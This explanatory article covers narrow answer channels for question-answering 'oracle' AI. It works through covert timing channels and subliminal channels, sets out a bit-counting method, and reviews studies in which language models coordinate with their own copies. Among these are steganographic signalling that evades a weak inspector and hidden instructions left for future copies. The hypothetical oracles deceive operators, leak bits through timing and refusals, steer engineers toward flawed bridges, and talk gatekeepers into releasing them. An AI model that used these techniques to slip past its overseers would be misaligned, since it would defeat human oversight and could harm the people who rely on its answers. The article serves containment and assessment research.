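# Steganography and low-bandwidth answer channels in question-answering AI

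## What a narrow answer channel is and why people propose one

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that its builders allow to affect the world only by answering questions. It has no robot body or internet connection; people type questions and read its answers. Stuart Armstrong's paper *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* contrasts this design with a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a "sovereign", which acts on its own goals. The oracle design is meant for people who have built, or expect to build, a very capable system and cannot tell whether its goals agree with theirs. A narrow answer channel further restricts the oracle to very short or tightly formatted answers, such as yes or no. "Answer channel" here means everything about an answer that someone outside can observe, including its content, timing and length, and whether it comes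 at all.

Armstrong gives several reasons to build an oracle. A physical box closes off the escape routes that a system with access to factories would have, which he counts as an achievement even if other routes stay open, and builders can add other precautions once the box exists. Libertarians, communists, utilitarians and religious groups would each have to give an autonomous AI their own conflicting values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He roughly measures difficulty by the length of the description each design needs, and by that measure a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle, though he warns against taking this too literally. The argument about values seems right but incomplete, because most interesting questions have many accurate answers and something has to choose among them.

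Eliezer Yudkowsky makes roughly this point in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness*. He writes that people who reinvent the oracle usually suppose that a system that only answers questions would need no goals. He replies that it needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to plan how to acquire knowledge and pick an answer from all possible responses. A person then reads the answer and does something because of it, so answering is itself a way of acting on the world. The proposal to narrow the channel is an attempt to minimize that influence.

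### Counting answers in bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely answers, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most 1 bit. Each further bit doubles the number of answers the oracle can choose from, so two bits distinguish 4 answers, three distinguish 8, and five distinguish 32. An oracle that names one of 32 candidate drugs therefore conveys up to 5 bits. In general, a choice among N answers carries at most log2 N bits, and a reader who already expects the answer learns less from it.

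A page of free text can carry far more information than a short answer. If each character on a 3,000-character page could be any of 26 letters or a space, with no pattern, the page would carry about 14,000 bits. Real English is far more predictable, but even at one bit per character the page could carry 3,000 bits. Short answers also add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers carry as much information as one choice among about a million.

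The count measures only how many different answers the oracle could have given, not whether its answer is true or what happens when somebody believes it.

### Persuasion, hidden messages and harmful decisions

People who discuss oracles often run together three dangers that a narrow channel affects quite differently.

An answer can be openly persuasive. Armstrong calls this social engineering and considers it the oracle's most dangerous tool. A system that can offer its operators a world without poverty or disease, and can guess each operator's weaknesses, may persuade them to release it. His evidence is a set of games in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played the gatekeeper, with a $10 reward for keeping him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. This is thin evidence, since the games were few, the stakes were small and both players were human.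 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written on containing AI, judged the games unscientific and designed to show that confinement is impossible. Still, they suggest that text alone can persuade some gatekeepers. Narrowing the channel helps here because a one-word answer leaves no room for an argument.

An answer can also hide a message for someone else. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that an observer does not notice it. Encryption, by contrast, hides a message's meaning but not its existence. Suppose an operator reads a paragraph about steel alloys and files it. The paragraph does not affect the operator, but its choice of words carries instructions to another AI system that later reads the file. Any person or system that can recover the hidden message is its receiver. A shorter answer has less room for such a message.

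A plain, short answer can also lead to a harmful decision. Suppose an engineer asks which of two reactor designs to build, and the oracle names the one with a flaw that nobody has found. The answer contains no argument and has no secret receiver, but the engineer follows it because they trust the oracle. Narrowing the channel does least against this danger, since the answer is already only 1 bit. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) propose guidelines for software that confines an AI. They want the software to guard against information leakage, social engineering and cyberattacks by the AI inside, and the bad choice of reactor does not fit easily under any of these headings.

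### Lampson's bill

Computer security researchers faced a version of this problem long before people worried about oracles. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, the "service", on confidential data. The service could fail to work as advertised, in which case its wrong outputs would be evidence of the fault. It could also leak the data to the service's owner, and the customer would generally see no sign of it. The confinement problem is how to stop an arbitrary program from leaking data.

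Lampson listed several routes for leaking data, from files that the owner collects later to small changes in how heavily the program uses the machine. The most instructive route for oracles is the bill. The owner has to get a copy of it, so nobody can close that route, and a service that sets the amount can encode data in it. If a bill can be anything from $0.00 to $99.99, there are 10,000 possible amounts, enough to encode a customer's four-digit PIN (about 13 bits). If the system instead rounds every bill down to a multiple of ten dollars, only ten amounts remain and the bill can carry at most one digit. Lampson estimated that a suitable restriction on the form of bills would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

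What it would take is something he called masking: the customer, and not the service, determines everything that goes into the channel. For a bill this is less absurd than it sounds. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the amount, and the service can only accept or reject the job, much as with an industrial purchase order. (A strict accountant would still charge the service 1 bit for the choice to reject, if the owner can see it.)

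Masking does not work for an oracle's answers. A customer can compute a bill, but people consult an oracle because they cannot compute the answer, or cannot do so soon enough. If they determined its answers themselves, they would have no reason to ask. The remaining option is to limit the channel's capacity, which is the largest number of bits it can reliably carry per use. Lampson suggested this as a less demanding alternative for customers who could tolerate some leakage, and a narrow answer channel applies it to an oracle's answers.

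He made the suggestion about covert channels in particular. Lampson defines a covert channel as one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as a program's effect on the load of the machine it runs on. Yampolskiy's *The AI containment problem* gives the example of an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe a timing channel as one that carries information by when something happens. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel that the service misuses, but later writers often call it covert too. In that wider sense, a covert channel is any route that carries information out of a system without being meant to carry it. An oracle's answers are a legitimate channel, and there are probably several covert ones around them. A short answer format restricts only the answers.

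Lampson thought it unlikely that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. He also noted that a program with any effect at all on the machine can send information through a noisy channel, though perhaps very slowly.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, added an observer who reads everything, whereas Lampson's customer may never look closely at the bill. In the prisoners' problem, which Simmons presented in 1983, two accomplices in widely separated cells can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered message, but he suspects that they want to plan an escape, so he insists on being able to read every word. The prisoners accept because they have no other way to coordinate. They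 expect forgeries, so they demand a way to tell genuine messages from fake ones. They must then plan the escape inside messages that look harmless to the warden. Researchers usually date the modern scientific study of steganography from this problem.

The concern about small hidden channels came out of arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) recounts that in 1978 the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could check and the American side could not forge, but such signatures could carry hidden information. About 10 bits are enough to identify one silo out of 1,000, so even a very small hidden channel could undo the secrecy the scheme was meant to protect.

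*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes the smallest possible case. Every message has two encrypted versions that decrypt to the same innocent text. The inspector decrypts the one that arrives, finds exactly the text he expected, and correctly concludes that the text contains nothing extra. The receiver can tell the two versions apart and learns 1 bit from which one arrived. Simmons called the channel "subliminal" because it is in plain view, yet under reasonable conditions detecting it is as hard as breaking the cipher.

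In this scheme, each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery, up to the limit of the check. His example is a 48-bit message with a 16-bit check attached, which gives a forger who guesses at random a 1 in 65,536 chance of success. If the prisoners use two versions of each message, the inspector still reads the same message, but twice as many ciphers count as genuine and the forger's chance doubles to 1 in 32,768.

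Whenever a sender has two acceptable ways to say the same thing, the choice between them can carry one bit of hidden information, and ordinary prose offers such choices in nearly every sentence. Wartime postal censors in the United States reworded telegrams to destroy any message the phrasing might carry. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied asking whether father was dead or deceased. An oracle that must answer yes or no has no synonyms to choose from. It can still send a signal through the answer it gives, but the people who set the question know exactly how many answers are possible.

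### Proposals to restrict an oracle's output

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle in *Thinking Inside the Box*. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, advises limiting the oracle's output. An oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" will need considerably longer to mount a successful social engineering attack. The paper then lists further measures in decreasing order of usefulness: resetting the oracle after each run, running it inside nested virtual machines so that it meets fake levels of reality, and restricting its input. Restricting input comes last because a very intelligent system can deduce a great deal from any question, and the people asking cannot know how much they have given away.

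Armstrong raises doubts in the same passage. An oracle has more chances to pass on a secret message when it gives more answers or when each answer has more options, such as the first three significant figures of a probability. He grants that the richer format may make up for this by reducing follow-up questions. A three-way answer carries about 1.6 bits and a choice among a thousand probabilities about 10, so one of the richer answers can leak as much as a little over six three-way answers. Which format leaks less therefore depends on how many questions people go on to ask. His more serious doubt is that limiting the channel does not prevent manipulation through the content of the answers, which an oracle could use to push human development in a direction of its choosing. He concludes that nobody could consider a superintelligent AI safe merely because it is in a box, and he expects more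 from work on the oracle's motivation. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, raises the related doubt that limiting leaked bits may not limit harm.

The idea of resetting predates the oracle literature. Lampson's first requirement for a confined program was that it keep no memory from one call to the next, because a service with memory can store data and wait for its owner to call. The philosopher Toby Ord combined resetting with the narrowest possible output, proposing an oracle that answers only yes-or-no questions and that its operators reset. *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button* examines whether an unfriendly system could still achieve its goals under those rules. It concludes that the system may be able to in principle, but that its chances in practice are unclear and depend on how well it can hide that its answers are dishonest.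 A later design, the low-bandwidth oracle, must pick its answer from a short list fixed in advance.

Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, restricted the questions as well as the answers. He was responding to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had called a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless" (a system that lets nothing out is no use to those outside). Under Yampolskiy's protocol, people ask only "safe questions", which a human could eventually answer without the AI's help. He also wanted all supervision of the system to go through unintelligent programs with no power to release it. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes his scheme as a series of levels that increasingly restrict both input and output.

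Yampolskiy's example is a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take about three years to develop and test. The scientist thinks them equally likely to work and asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one of them works, a scientist who chooses blindly will have the cure after four and a half years on average. With an honest AI it takes three years, and with one that always lies it takes six. The lie delays the cure by a year and a half compared with the average for a coin toss, but a coin toss could have led to the same outcome. The answer also fits in 1 bit, and Yampolskiy points out that this makes it hard to hide any additional message in it. A panel of experts would review each question for safety beforehand. He believed the protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI knew every detail of it.

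That is a strong claim, and it holds only for questions that people could answer unaided, with options they think equally likely and would accept either way. The cancer example is defined to meet these conditions. In a real laboratory, the experts would have to judge that neither candidate has a hidden fault worse than failure, even though they had turned to a more capable system for help on that very matter. It is hard to say how many valuable questions would meet the conditions.

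Yampolskiy himself thinks long-term secure confinement is unlikely and hopes the protocol will give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution. His later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and treats powerful AI systems as uncontainable, partly on the basis of a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can decide, for every possible program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. The proof has less bearing on a narrow channel than it might seem to, because a laboratory that accepts only 1-bit answers is limiting how much can come out whatever the program does, not trying to predict what it will do.

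A narrow channel would probably provide little more than temporary protection, partly because the people who run it may not keep it narrow. A laboratory that gets good results from yes-or-no answers will be tempted to ask for a choice from a list of 32, which adds only 4 bits. Next it will want a sentence or two of explanation, and even at one bit per character, a 500-character explanation is 500 bits.

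## Deciding what the system wants, what it knows and who else reads its answers

Even if a laboratory keeps its answer channel at 1 bit, an assessor cannot tell from that limit alone whether the system is safe to use, because the same "yes" may be harmless from one system and dangerous from another. The assessor first has to write down what they assume the system wants, how well they think it can predict its readers, and whether anyone or anything else reads its answers. Two careful assessors can agree on the number of bits and still reach opposite conclusions if they make different assumptions about these questions.

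### What the system wants

A system might care only about the question in front of it. If the builders score each answer and give the reward before they ask anything else (an episodic reward), a system that wants only this reward gains nothing from later events. It therefore has no reason to give a worse answer today in exchange for influence next month. A system that cares about later events might do so, which would make it a strategic sender, meaning a system that chooses what to transmit for the effect it will have.

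A system that cares only about the current question can still do this, because its score may depend on events in the world. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions an oracle that predicts a stock will rise. Investors who believe the prediction may bid up the price, and the oracle then earns its reward for an outcome it caused. So the assessor also needs to know when the builders determine the reward and what the answer could have changed by then.

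If the system has longer-term aims, harmless answers can add up to a harmful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke show how this could happen even with two separate oracles. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they cannot check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, which the operators will then put together. It's less clear how two oracles that have never communicated would settle on the same dangerous message, and the experiments described below are relevant to this question.

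An assessor will rarely know the system's aims for certain. Builders choose what to reward, but training may produce a system that pursues a different goal.

### How well it can predict its readers

An oracle limited to one-word answers cannot argue, so its influence depends on predicting which word leads to which action. Research on focal points, options that stand out enough for people to choose the same one without communicating, offers some evidence of how well current systems guess human choices. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 language models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They ran each question 90 times, using three random orders of the options. Their score is the probability that two randomly chosen respondents pick the same option,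 multiplied by the number of options. Random picking scores about 1, and unanimous agreement on a five-option question scores 5.

When told to coordinate, people in Nottingham scored 2.18. Mixing in answers from GPT-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, lowered the human score by 0.87, so the model and the people often chose different things. Given a choice of five times in the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. Given a choice of five years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number.

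A hint removed part of this gap. Telling the model that it and its partner were both from Nottingham reduced the drop from 0.87 to 0.49, and the equivalent hint for Amsterdam reduced the drop there from 0.54 to 0.09. An oracle that has worked with the same engineers for a year would have much more information about them than their home city.

The engineers' behaviour may also be easier to predict than a stranger's preferences, since people who ask a yes-or-no question have usually decided what they will do with either answer. It would therefore be unwise to assume that the system can't predict how its readers will act.

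### Assuming the worst, or fitting the assumptions to existing models

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle's aims and abilities instead of guessing at them. In their model, someone asks a question and the oracle picks one output. Most outputs end the episode. At least one eventually leads to the oracle's release, which earns a larger reward than anything else, including a correct answer. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, so it finds that output and chooses it. The model applies equally whether the output is a bribe, a threat or an accurate answer with slow consequences.

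They assume an arbitrarily intelligent system because nobody knows how powerful AI systems could become, how easily answers can manipulate people, or what precautions the people running an oracle would take. A design that holds against such a system should also hold against weaker ones, so the assessor doesn't have to settle any of these questions. Unlike most measurements of AI systems, the assumption also stays valid when a better model comes out.

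This seems a good reason to start from the worst case, but it gives the assessor limited help. The model assumes that any unrestricted text channel fails, so it cannot help anyone compare two such channels or estimate how likely an escape is. The safety of a narrow channel depends entirely on the list of permitted answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke require a list that people know or strongly suspect to be safe, and they think it highly unlikely that either "yes" or "no" would release an oracle. That is plausible for two answers, but with a list of a thousand, an assessor who is extremely pessimistic about the system would also have to be fairly confident in the people who wrote the list. The model's pessimism is also specifically about escape, and a system could do harm without escaping, for example if it wanted a certain bridge to collapse.

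The case for weaker assumptions is that people can test existing models and that excessive caution has drawbacks. For example, restricting an honest but error-prone system to yes or no removes the explanation in which a reviewer might have spotted a mistake. But test results apply only to the model tested. One reasonable compromise is to assume the system has bad aims, since nobody can yet measure aims well, but to measure its abilities and allow a generous margin for the next model.

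### Who could receive a hidden message

A hidden message has no effect unless a receiver recovers it and acts on it, so it is lost if the only readers are people who see an ordinary word. People exchanging secret messages usually agree on a code first, but two AI systems might not have to. Schroeder de Witt argues that systems with enough common knowledge of the world also share preferred labels for things, and that these labels can serve as a codebook and let even one bit do serious harm. The systems may not need a secret key either, if the channel is unpredictable enough to hide a message in. A page of prose probably is, but a single yes-or-no answer is very unlikely to be.

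| Possible receiver | How the answer reaches it | What it would need to share with the sender |
|---|---|---|
| A human accomplice | They read the answer, or see what people do because of it | A code, and a reason to help |
| Another copy of the same model, running now | An operator or a program passes the answer on | The same habits, which it already has, and enough context to know that there is something to look for |
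| A later copy of the same model | It reads old files, reports or computer code | The same habits, and a convention that it can work out afresh, since it has no memory of the sender |
| A different AI system | It reads published or forwarded answers | Similar training data, and habits that happen to match |
| A model that someone trains on the answers | The answers are part of its training data | Probably a similar starting point, though it may pick up a trait without decoding anything |

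It is easy to overlook that a later copy of the system may read its answers. Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, describe a compromised model that hides instructions in ordinary-looking text. After people withdraw that model from service, a future copy finds the instructions and resumes its objective. Resetting the oracle after each question does not prevent this, because its answers stay in other people's files.

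An assessor can at least ask where the answers go. If they go into a shared document that an AI assistant summarises, the assessor should treat that assistant as a possible receiver.

### Whether language models settle on the same convention

A sender and a receiver that have never communicated need to arrive at the same code independently, and several groups have tested whether language models can do something like this. The simplest tests check only whether two copies give the same answer. In the study by Aharon and colleagues, people in Nottingham who were told only to pick an option scored 1.20, close to random, while Llama models scored 2.21 and Qwen models 1.99, with each family scored separately. When told to coordinate, people scored 2.18, Llama models 2.50 and Qwen models 2.14. The study's text has people clearly ahead in Nottingham, which does not quite match these figures. More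 reasoning did not help the models. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first option on a shuffled list.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked open questions, such as "name a city", with no list of answers to choose from. They put 12 such questions to 16 models, 50 times each under each instruction, and to 301 people. The table below gives the chance that two respondents gave the same answer.

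| Instruction | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name anything valid | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

When the models had to match a partner they had no contact with, they switched from their usual answers to ones that another system was likely to choose. They chose 1 in 5.8% of cases when they only had to name a positive number, but in 78.8% when they had to match a partner. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but made little difference to the results on average. These results are fairly strong evidence that copies of a model share a set of obvious choices, and that different models share a smaller set. But matching a number is much easier than independently choosing halves of the same dangerous message, as two oracles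 would have to do, because no option there is as obvious as the number 1.

Models that interact repeatedly can also develop a convention without being given one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes simulations with populations of 24 agents. Randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five games and did not know that they belonged to a population. With three of the four models tested, the whole population was using the same letter by round 15, and populations of up to 200 also reached agreement. Some letters became the convention much more often than others, even for models that had shown no preference on their first move. So an assessor who tests one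 copy alone may not be able to predict which convention a group will adopt.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubted that anything had emerged, arguing that the rules of the game made agreement almost automatic and that the models could be repeating published research on such games. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and named repeating a successful choice as the best move. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered that the models treated the game as one with a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the population would never have agreed. The reply is fairly convincing about how agreement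 spread. The dispute matters less for someone assessing an oracle, because a convention that two systems both learned from training data would work just as well as one they invented.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar game with six models. When every agent saw the same ten names in the same order, the models appeared to agree by the 50th interaction, the earliest point at which the test could detect agreement. When each agent got its own order, the models still converged on the same name, but most took between 75 and 129 interactions, and one model took far longer and failed in one run out of three. A fixed order of permitted answers therefore gives a sender and a receiver something else in common, which operators can remove by shuffling the list.

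In all these games, both sides choose and neither has anything to tell the other. Shirnin and Kudelya tested signalling. One copy of a model saw two words, learned which was the target, and wrote a description of each. A separate copy read the descriptions and had to name the target. The researchers ran each of 300 word pairs twice, once with each word as the target, and counted a success only if the receiver was right both times. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Five of the seven models scored above 90% when they could signal openly, often by stating which word was the target.

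The researchers then told the sender to hide the signal from an outside reader, and counted an attempt as a failure if a small inspecting model flagged it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 91.67% of pairs and Gemini 3 Flash on 64%. The other five models succeeded on 4.67% to 38.67%, in some cases because they ran out of space while working out how to hide the signal. On 30 pairs where three of the models had each succeeded in signaling to copies of themselves, signals between different models got through 40% to 83% of the time.

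These figures show that in 2026 at least one model could pass a bit to its own copy without a casual reader noticing. They don't show that models do this without being told to, since the researchers had explained the game to both sides. The inspector, GPT-4o-mini, was also weak and looked only for signals an ordinary reader would notice. And the sender had two whole descriptions to hide one bit in, far more room than a yes-or-no oracle has.

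### A yes-or-no oracle and a bridge

Suppose engineers ask a yes-or-no oracle whether a bridge design is safe. They will build it if the answer is yes and redesign it if the answer is no. One in ten of the designs they submit has a serious flaw that their own checks missed.

The first case is an oracle whose only goal is to answer this question correctly, and which is wrong 2% of the time. The chance that the engineers build a flawed bridge is 2% of 10%, or 0.2%. The assessor only has to judge the oracle's competence, and a wider channel might make the bridge safer, because the oracle could then point out a beam that may be flawed.

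Now suppose the system is a strategic sender that wants a bridge to collapse, and only the engineers learn its answer. It says yes to every flawed design, so the chance of building one rises to 10%. That is fifty times the chance with the indifferent system, but the same as if the engineers had built without asking. If they send every approved design to a second team that catches nine flaws in ten, the chance falls to 1%. The assessor can defend this limit without knowing how clever the system is, as long as no more than one design in ten is flawed. That share may rise over time, because engineers who have had a year of good answers may check their own work less carefully.

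Finally, suppose the strategic sender has a receiver. Another copy of the model handles purchasing for the building contractor, and it learns whether the oracle approved the design. The sender can use its answer to tell the copy one fact unrelated to bridges, such as whether the engineers have begun to suspect it. If that fact is equally likely to be true or false, the answer will be right about the bridge only half the time, and engineers who mix in designs they already understand would soon notice the errors. But the sender may need to signal only once, and a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

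The chance of building a flawed bridge is still at most 10%. But the harm that the receiver does depends on what the contractor's system can buy, sign or switch off, and no fact about the bridge limits that. The assessor would also have to examine the contractor's system and judge whether the two copies could have arrived at the same code without the prompting supplied in the experiments. Hiding the oracle's answer from the contractor would not help much, because its system would still detect whether anyone had ordered the steel.

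## Counting every bit that leaves the system

An oracle that answers yes or no gives 1 bit per question only if nobody can observe anything else about the answer. The engineers who asked about the bridge would probably say that theirs gave them 1 bit, but if it took four seconds over one design and fifty over the next, and declined to answer about a third design, anyone who noticed received more than 1 bit per question. Such variation is harmless when the system is indifferent, but a strategic sender could choose it, so the assessor has to count everything the sender could have chosen.

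The count has five steps:

1. List every feature of an answer that someone outside can observe.
2. For each feature, count the values that an observer could tell apart.
3. Take the base-2 logarithm of each number.
4. Add the logarithms to get the bits per question.
5. Multiply by the largest number of questions that anyone may ask.

Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers of values. If an answer can have three contents and arrive at 60 different times, there are 180 combinations, and log2 180 equals log2 3 plus log2 60. This sum is an upper limit on what the oracle can send. Schroeder de Witt gives a limit of the same form for Lampson's customer, whose worst-case leak is the channel's capacity times the number of messages. The true limit is lower if some combinations cannot occur. For example, an oracle that always refuses within the first second, but takes up to a minute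 to answer yes or no, has only 121 combinations. An assessor should use the lower limit only if something other than the oracle enforces the restriction.

Most mistakes probably happen in the first step, because the arithmetic doesn't show when a feature is missing. Suppose the oracle can type "yes" or "no" with or without a capital letter, and with or without a full stop. It then has four ways to write each answer, which adds 2 bits to the nominal 1. If it can also add up to 15 spaces at the end, the 16 possible lengths add 4 more bits. A small program that turns the text into a green or red light removes all 6 extra bits.

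The second step depends on who is watching. A person with a wristwatch can time an answer to the second, but a computer on the same network may be able to time it to the millisecond, which gives 60,000 possible times in a minute. Other observers see less than the operators do. Someone who intercepts encrypted answers cannot read them, but may still be able to tell "yes" from "no" because "yes" is one character longer.

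The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), part of the *Rainbow Books* series, was the US government's manual for this kind of count. It tells analysts to assume that there is no noise, such as network delays that blur the timing, that no other programs are running on the machine, and that sender and receiver lose no time synchronising. Other programs can cut a channel's rate by up to about 75%, but only when the machine is busy, and an analyst can't rely on that. For channels that run in parallel, the manual adds the rates.

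### A yes-or-no oracle that sends 749 bits

Suppose an oracle may answer yes, answer no, or refuse. These three responses carry log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it may respond at any whole second within a minute, the timing carries up to log2 60, or about 5.91 bits. Together they carry up to 7.49 bits per question, almost four-fifths of it from timing. Over 100 questions, that is about 749 bits, though the operators may believe they have allowed only 100.

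| What an observer can see | Bits per question | Bits in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, no or refusal, at any second in a minute | 7.49 | 749 |
| Yes or no (refusals appear as "no"), at any second in a minute | 6.91 | 691 |
| Yes, no or refusal, always at the end of the minute | 1.58 | 158 |
| Yes or no (refusals appear as "no"), always at the end of the minute | 1 | 100 |

Releasing answers at a fixed time keeps 591 bits from leaving the system, and the engineers wait at most 59 seconds per question. For most uses of an oracle, this seems well worth the wait. The operators have to choose a long enough interval, because an oracle that can miss the deadline has another way to refuse.

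Treating a refusal as "no" saves only 58 bits, and the drawbacks outweigh that saving. Readers can no longer distinguish "this design is unsafe" from "I can't tell", and an honest oracle's doubts are useful. The wording of the question also matters more. If engineers ask whether a bridge is safe, a refusal that appears as "no" leads them to redesign it. If they ask whether the bridge has a flaw, the same rule leads them to build a bridge that the oracle could not assess. Engineers should therefore word each question so that "no" leads to the more cautious action.

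One mechanism can do both jobs. The operators give the oracle a memory cell that holds a single bit and starts at "no". The oracle may change it to "yes" during the minute. When the minute ends, a separate program that the oracle cannot influence reads the cell and lights the lamp. A refusal, a crash and a late answer all look like "no", and nobody learns when the oracle chose its answer. This covers only the answer, so if the oracle shares a machine or a power supply with anything else, the operators need to count separately the bits it could leak through the load it puts on them.

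Operators who want to keep refusals can take the decision to refuse away from the oracle. Otherwise a refusal can leak information, as research on databases shows. Suppose a database reveals the highest salary in any group, but refuses when the answer would expose one person's pay. It gives $90,000 as the highest salary among Ann, Ben and Carla, and then refuses to give the highest among Ann and Ben. It would refuse only if that figure were lower, so the refusal reveals that Carla earns $90,000. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed that such a system decide whether to refuse by looking only at the questions and its earlier answers, never at the true answer to the current question. The person asking could then predict the refusal and would learn nothing from it. An oracle's operators could similarly have a panel or a simple program reject questions before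 the oracle sees them. Those refusals would carry no bits from the oracle, though the oracle could no longer use them to express doubt.

### Follow-up questions

Every answer in a series matters, not just the last one that people act on, because each answer can determine the next question. Suppose an engineer looking for a fault in a power station asks an oracle whether it is in the cooling system. If the oracle answers yes, she asks about the pumps, and if it answers no, she asks about the turbine. Two answers lead her to one of four places, and ten lead her to one of 1,024. The oracle has in effect chosen one repair out of 1,024, although each question allowed only two answers.

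The earlier answers determined which questions she asked, so they count in full. Her questions add nothing to the total, because they follow from the answers, but they can reveal those answers to other readers. Someone who sees only her second question, about the pumps, knows that the first answer was yes.

If ten questions are on unrelated subjects, and the answers go to ten people who never share them, the assessor could reasonably treat each answer as a separate 1-bit channel. But in practice the same few people tend to ask all the questions. Splitting the questions between two oracles doesn't help if someone combines the answers.

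The fifth step also assumes that somebody limits the number of questions. Suppose instead that the limit is an hour, and that a program asks the next question as soon as the last answer arrives. A sender can now gain by answering quickly. *The Rainbow Books* include a method for this case, which is to count the different sequences of answers that fit into t seconds, take the logarithm, and divide by t. Write N(t) for the number of sequences that last exactly t seconds. For the oracle with refusals and free timing, the first answer can be any of three and can take anything from 1 to 60 seconds, so

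N(t) = 3 × [N(t − 1) + N(t − 2) + … + N(t − 60)].

In long sessions, N(t) grows about fourfold every second, so the oracle can send about 2 bits per second, or 7,200 bits an hour. If it gets only one question a minute, it can send at most 449 bits an hour. The faster exchange needs about 2,700 questions an hour, a pace that a program could keep up but human operators could not.

### Asking again until the answer pleases

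People who get an unwelcome answer often ask again. Suppose operators ask the system the same yes-or-no question up to eight times and stop at the first yes. That yes can come on any of the eight attempts or not at all, so someone who watches the attempts sees one of nine outcomes, which can carry up to 3.17 bits. Someone who sees only the final answer still gets at most 1 bit.

The number of bits understates the problem when an operator can reject an answer and ask again. Rewording the question tells the system something about what the operator wants to hear, even if they reset it in between. If the system is naming one of 32 drugs and steering the operator towards a particular one, it can name that drug every time, and it succeeds if the operator accepts it once. Rejecting an answer is sometimes a sound use of judgement, but asking again also gives the system another attempt.

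Repetition also undoes the protection that noise provides. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) describes a channel that delivers one bit about every 17 minutes and gets a quarter of them wrong. A receiver who repeatedly requests the same yes-or-no answer and takes the majority result can be 99% sure of it after about five hours. If an oracle's operators randomly flipped a quarter of its answers, a user could reach the same confidence by asking a question about 18 times.

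Operators can avoid most of this by deciding how many attempts they will make before they ask the first question. The assessor should then count every attempt that anyone saw, including those the operators threw away.

### How computer security handled leaks it could not close

The US Defense Department faced leaks of this kind in computers that held data at several levels of secrecy and served users with different clearances. A hostile program with access to secret files could not send them openly to a user without clearance, but it could use a covert channel. For example, it might fill a shared table so that the other user's program got an error when it tried to open a file. Such an error works much like an oracle's refusal. According to *The Rainbow Books*, a channel of this sort could carry about 48 bits per second on one IBM computer of the period.

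Designers removed such channels where possible, for instance by giving each secrecy level its own share of memory, and slowed down the rest. They could delay the error message, for example, with little effect on ordinary users, who rarely see one. Another channel used the numbers that the computer assigned to new programs. The numbers were normally consecutive, so a receiver could start two programs and tell from their numbers whether the sender had started one in between. Assigning the numbers at random nearly closed this channel, with almost no drawbacks. For leaks that remained, designers kept records, hoping to deter people from exploiting the leaks. The records could seldom show what had leaked, since the sender could encrypt it first.

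The department's security criteria, known as the Orange Book, included a short chapter called *A Guideline on Covert Channels* that set thresholds for all this. The 1993 manual repeats them:

| Rate of the leak | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | Too fast for any system that people call secure |
| Over 1 bit per second | Remove it, or slow it to 1 bit per second or less, wherever possible |
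| Over 0.1 bits per second | Remove it if possible, and otherwise be able to record its use |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Ignore it |

The figure of 100 came from the speed of computer terminals at the time. A leak of 1 bit per second counted as acceptable in most settings, largely because lower limits would have made the machines worse for other users. The National Computer Security Center admitted that no specific policy justified the figures of 0.1 and 1.

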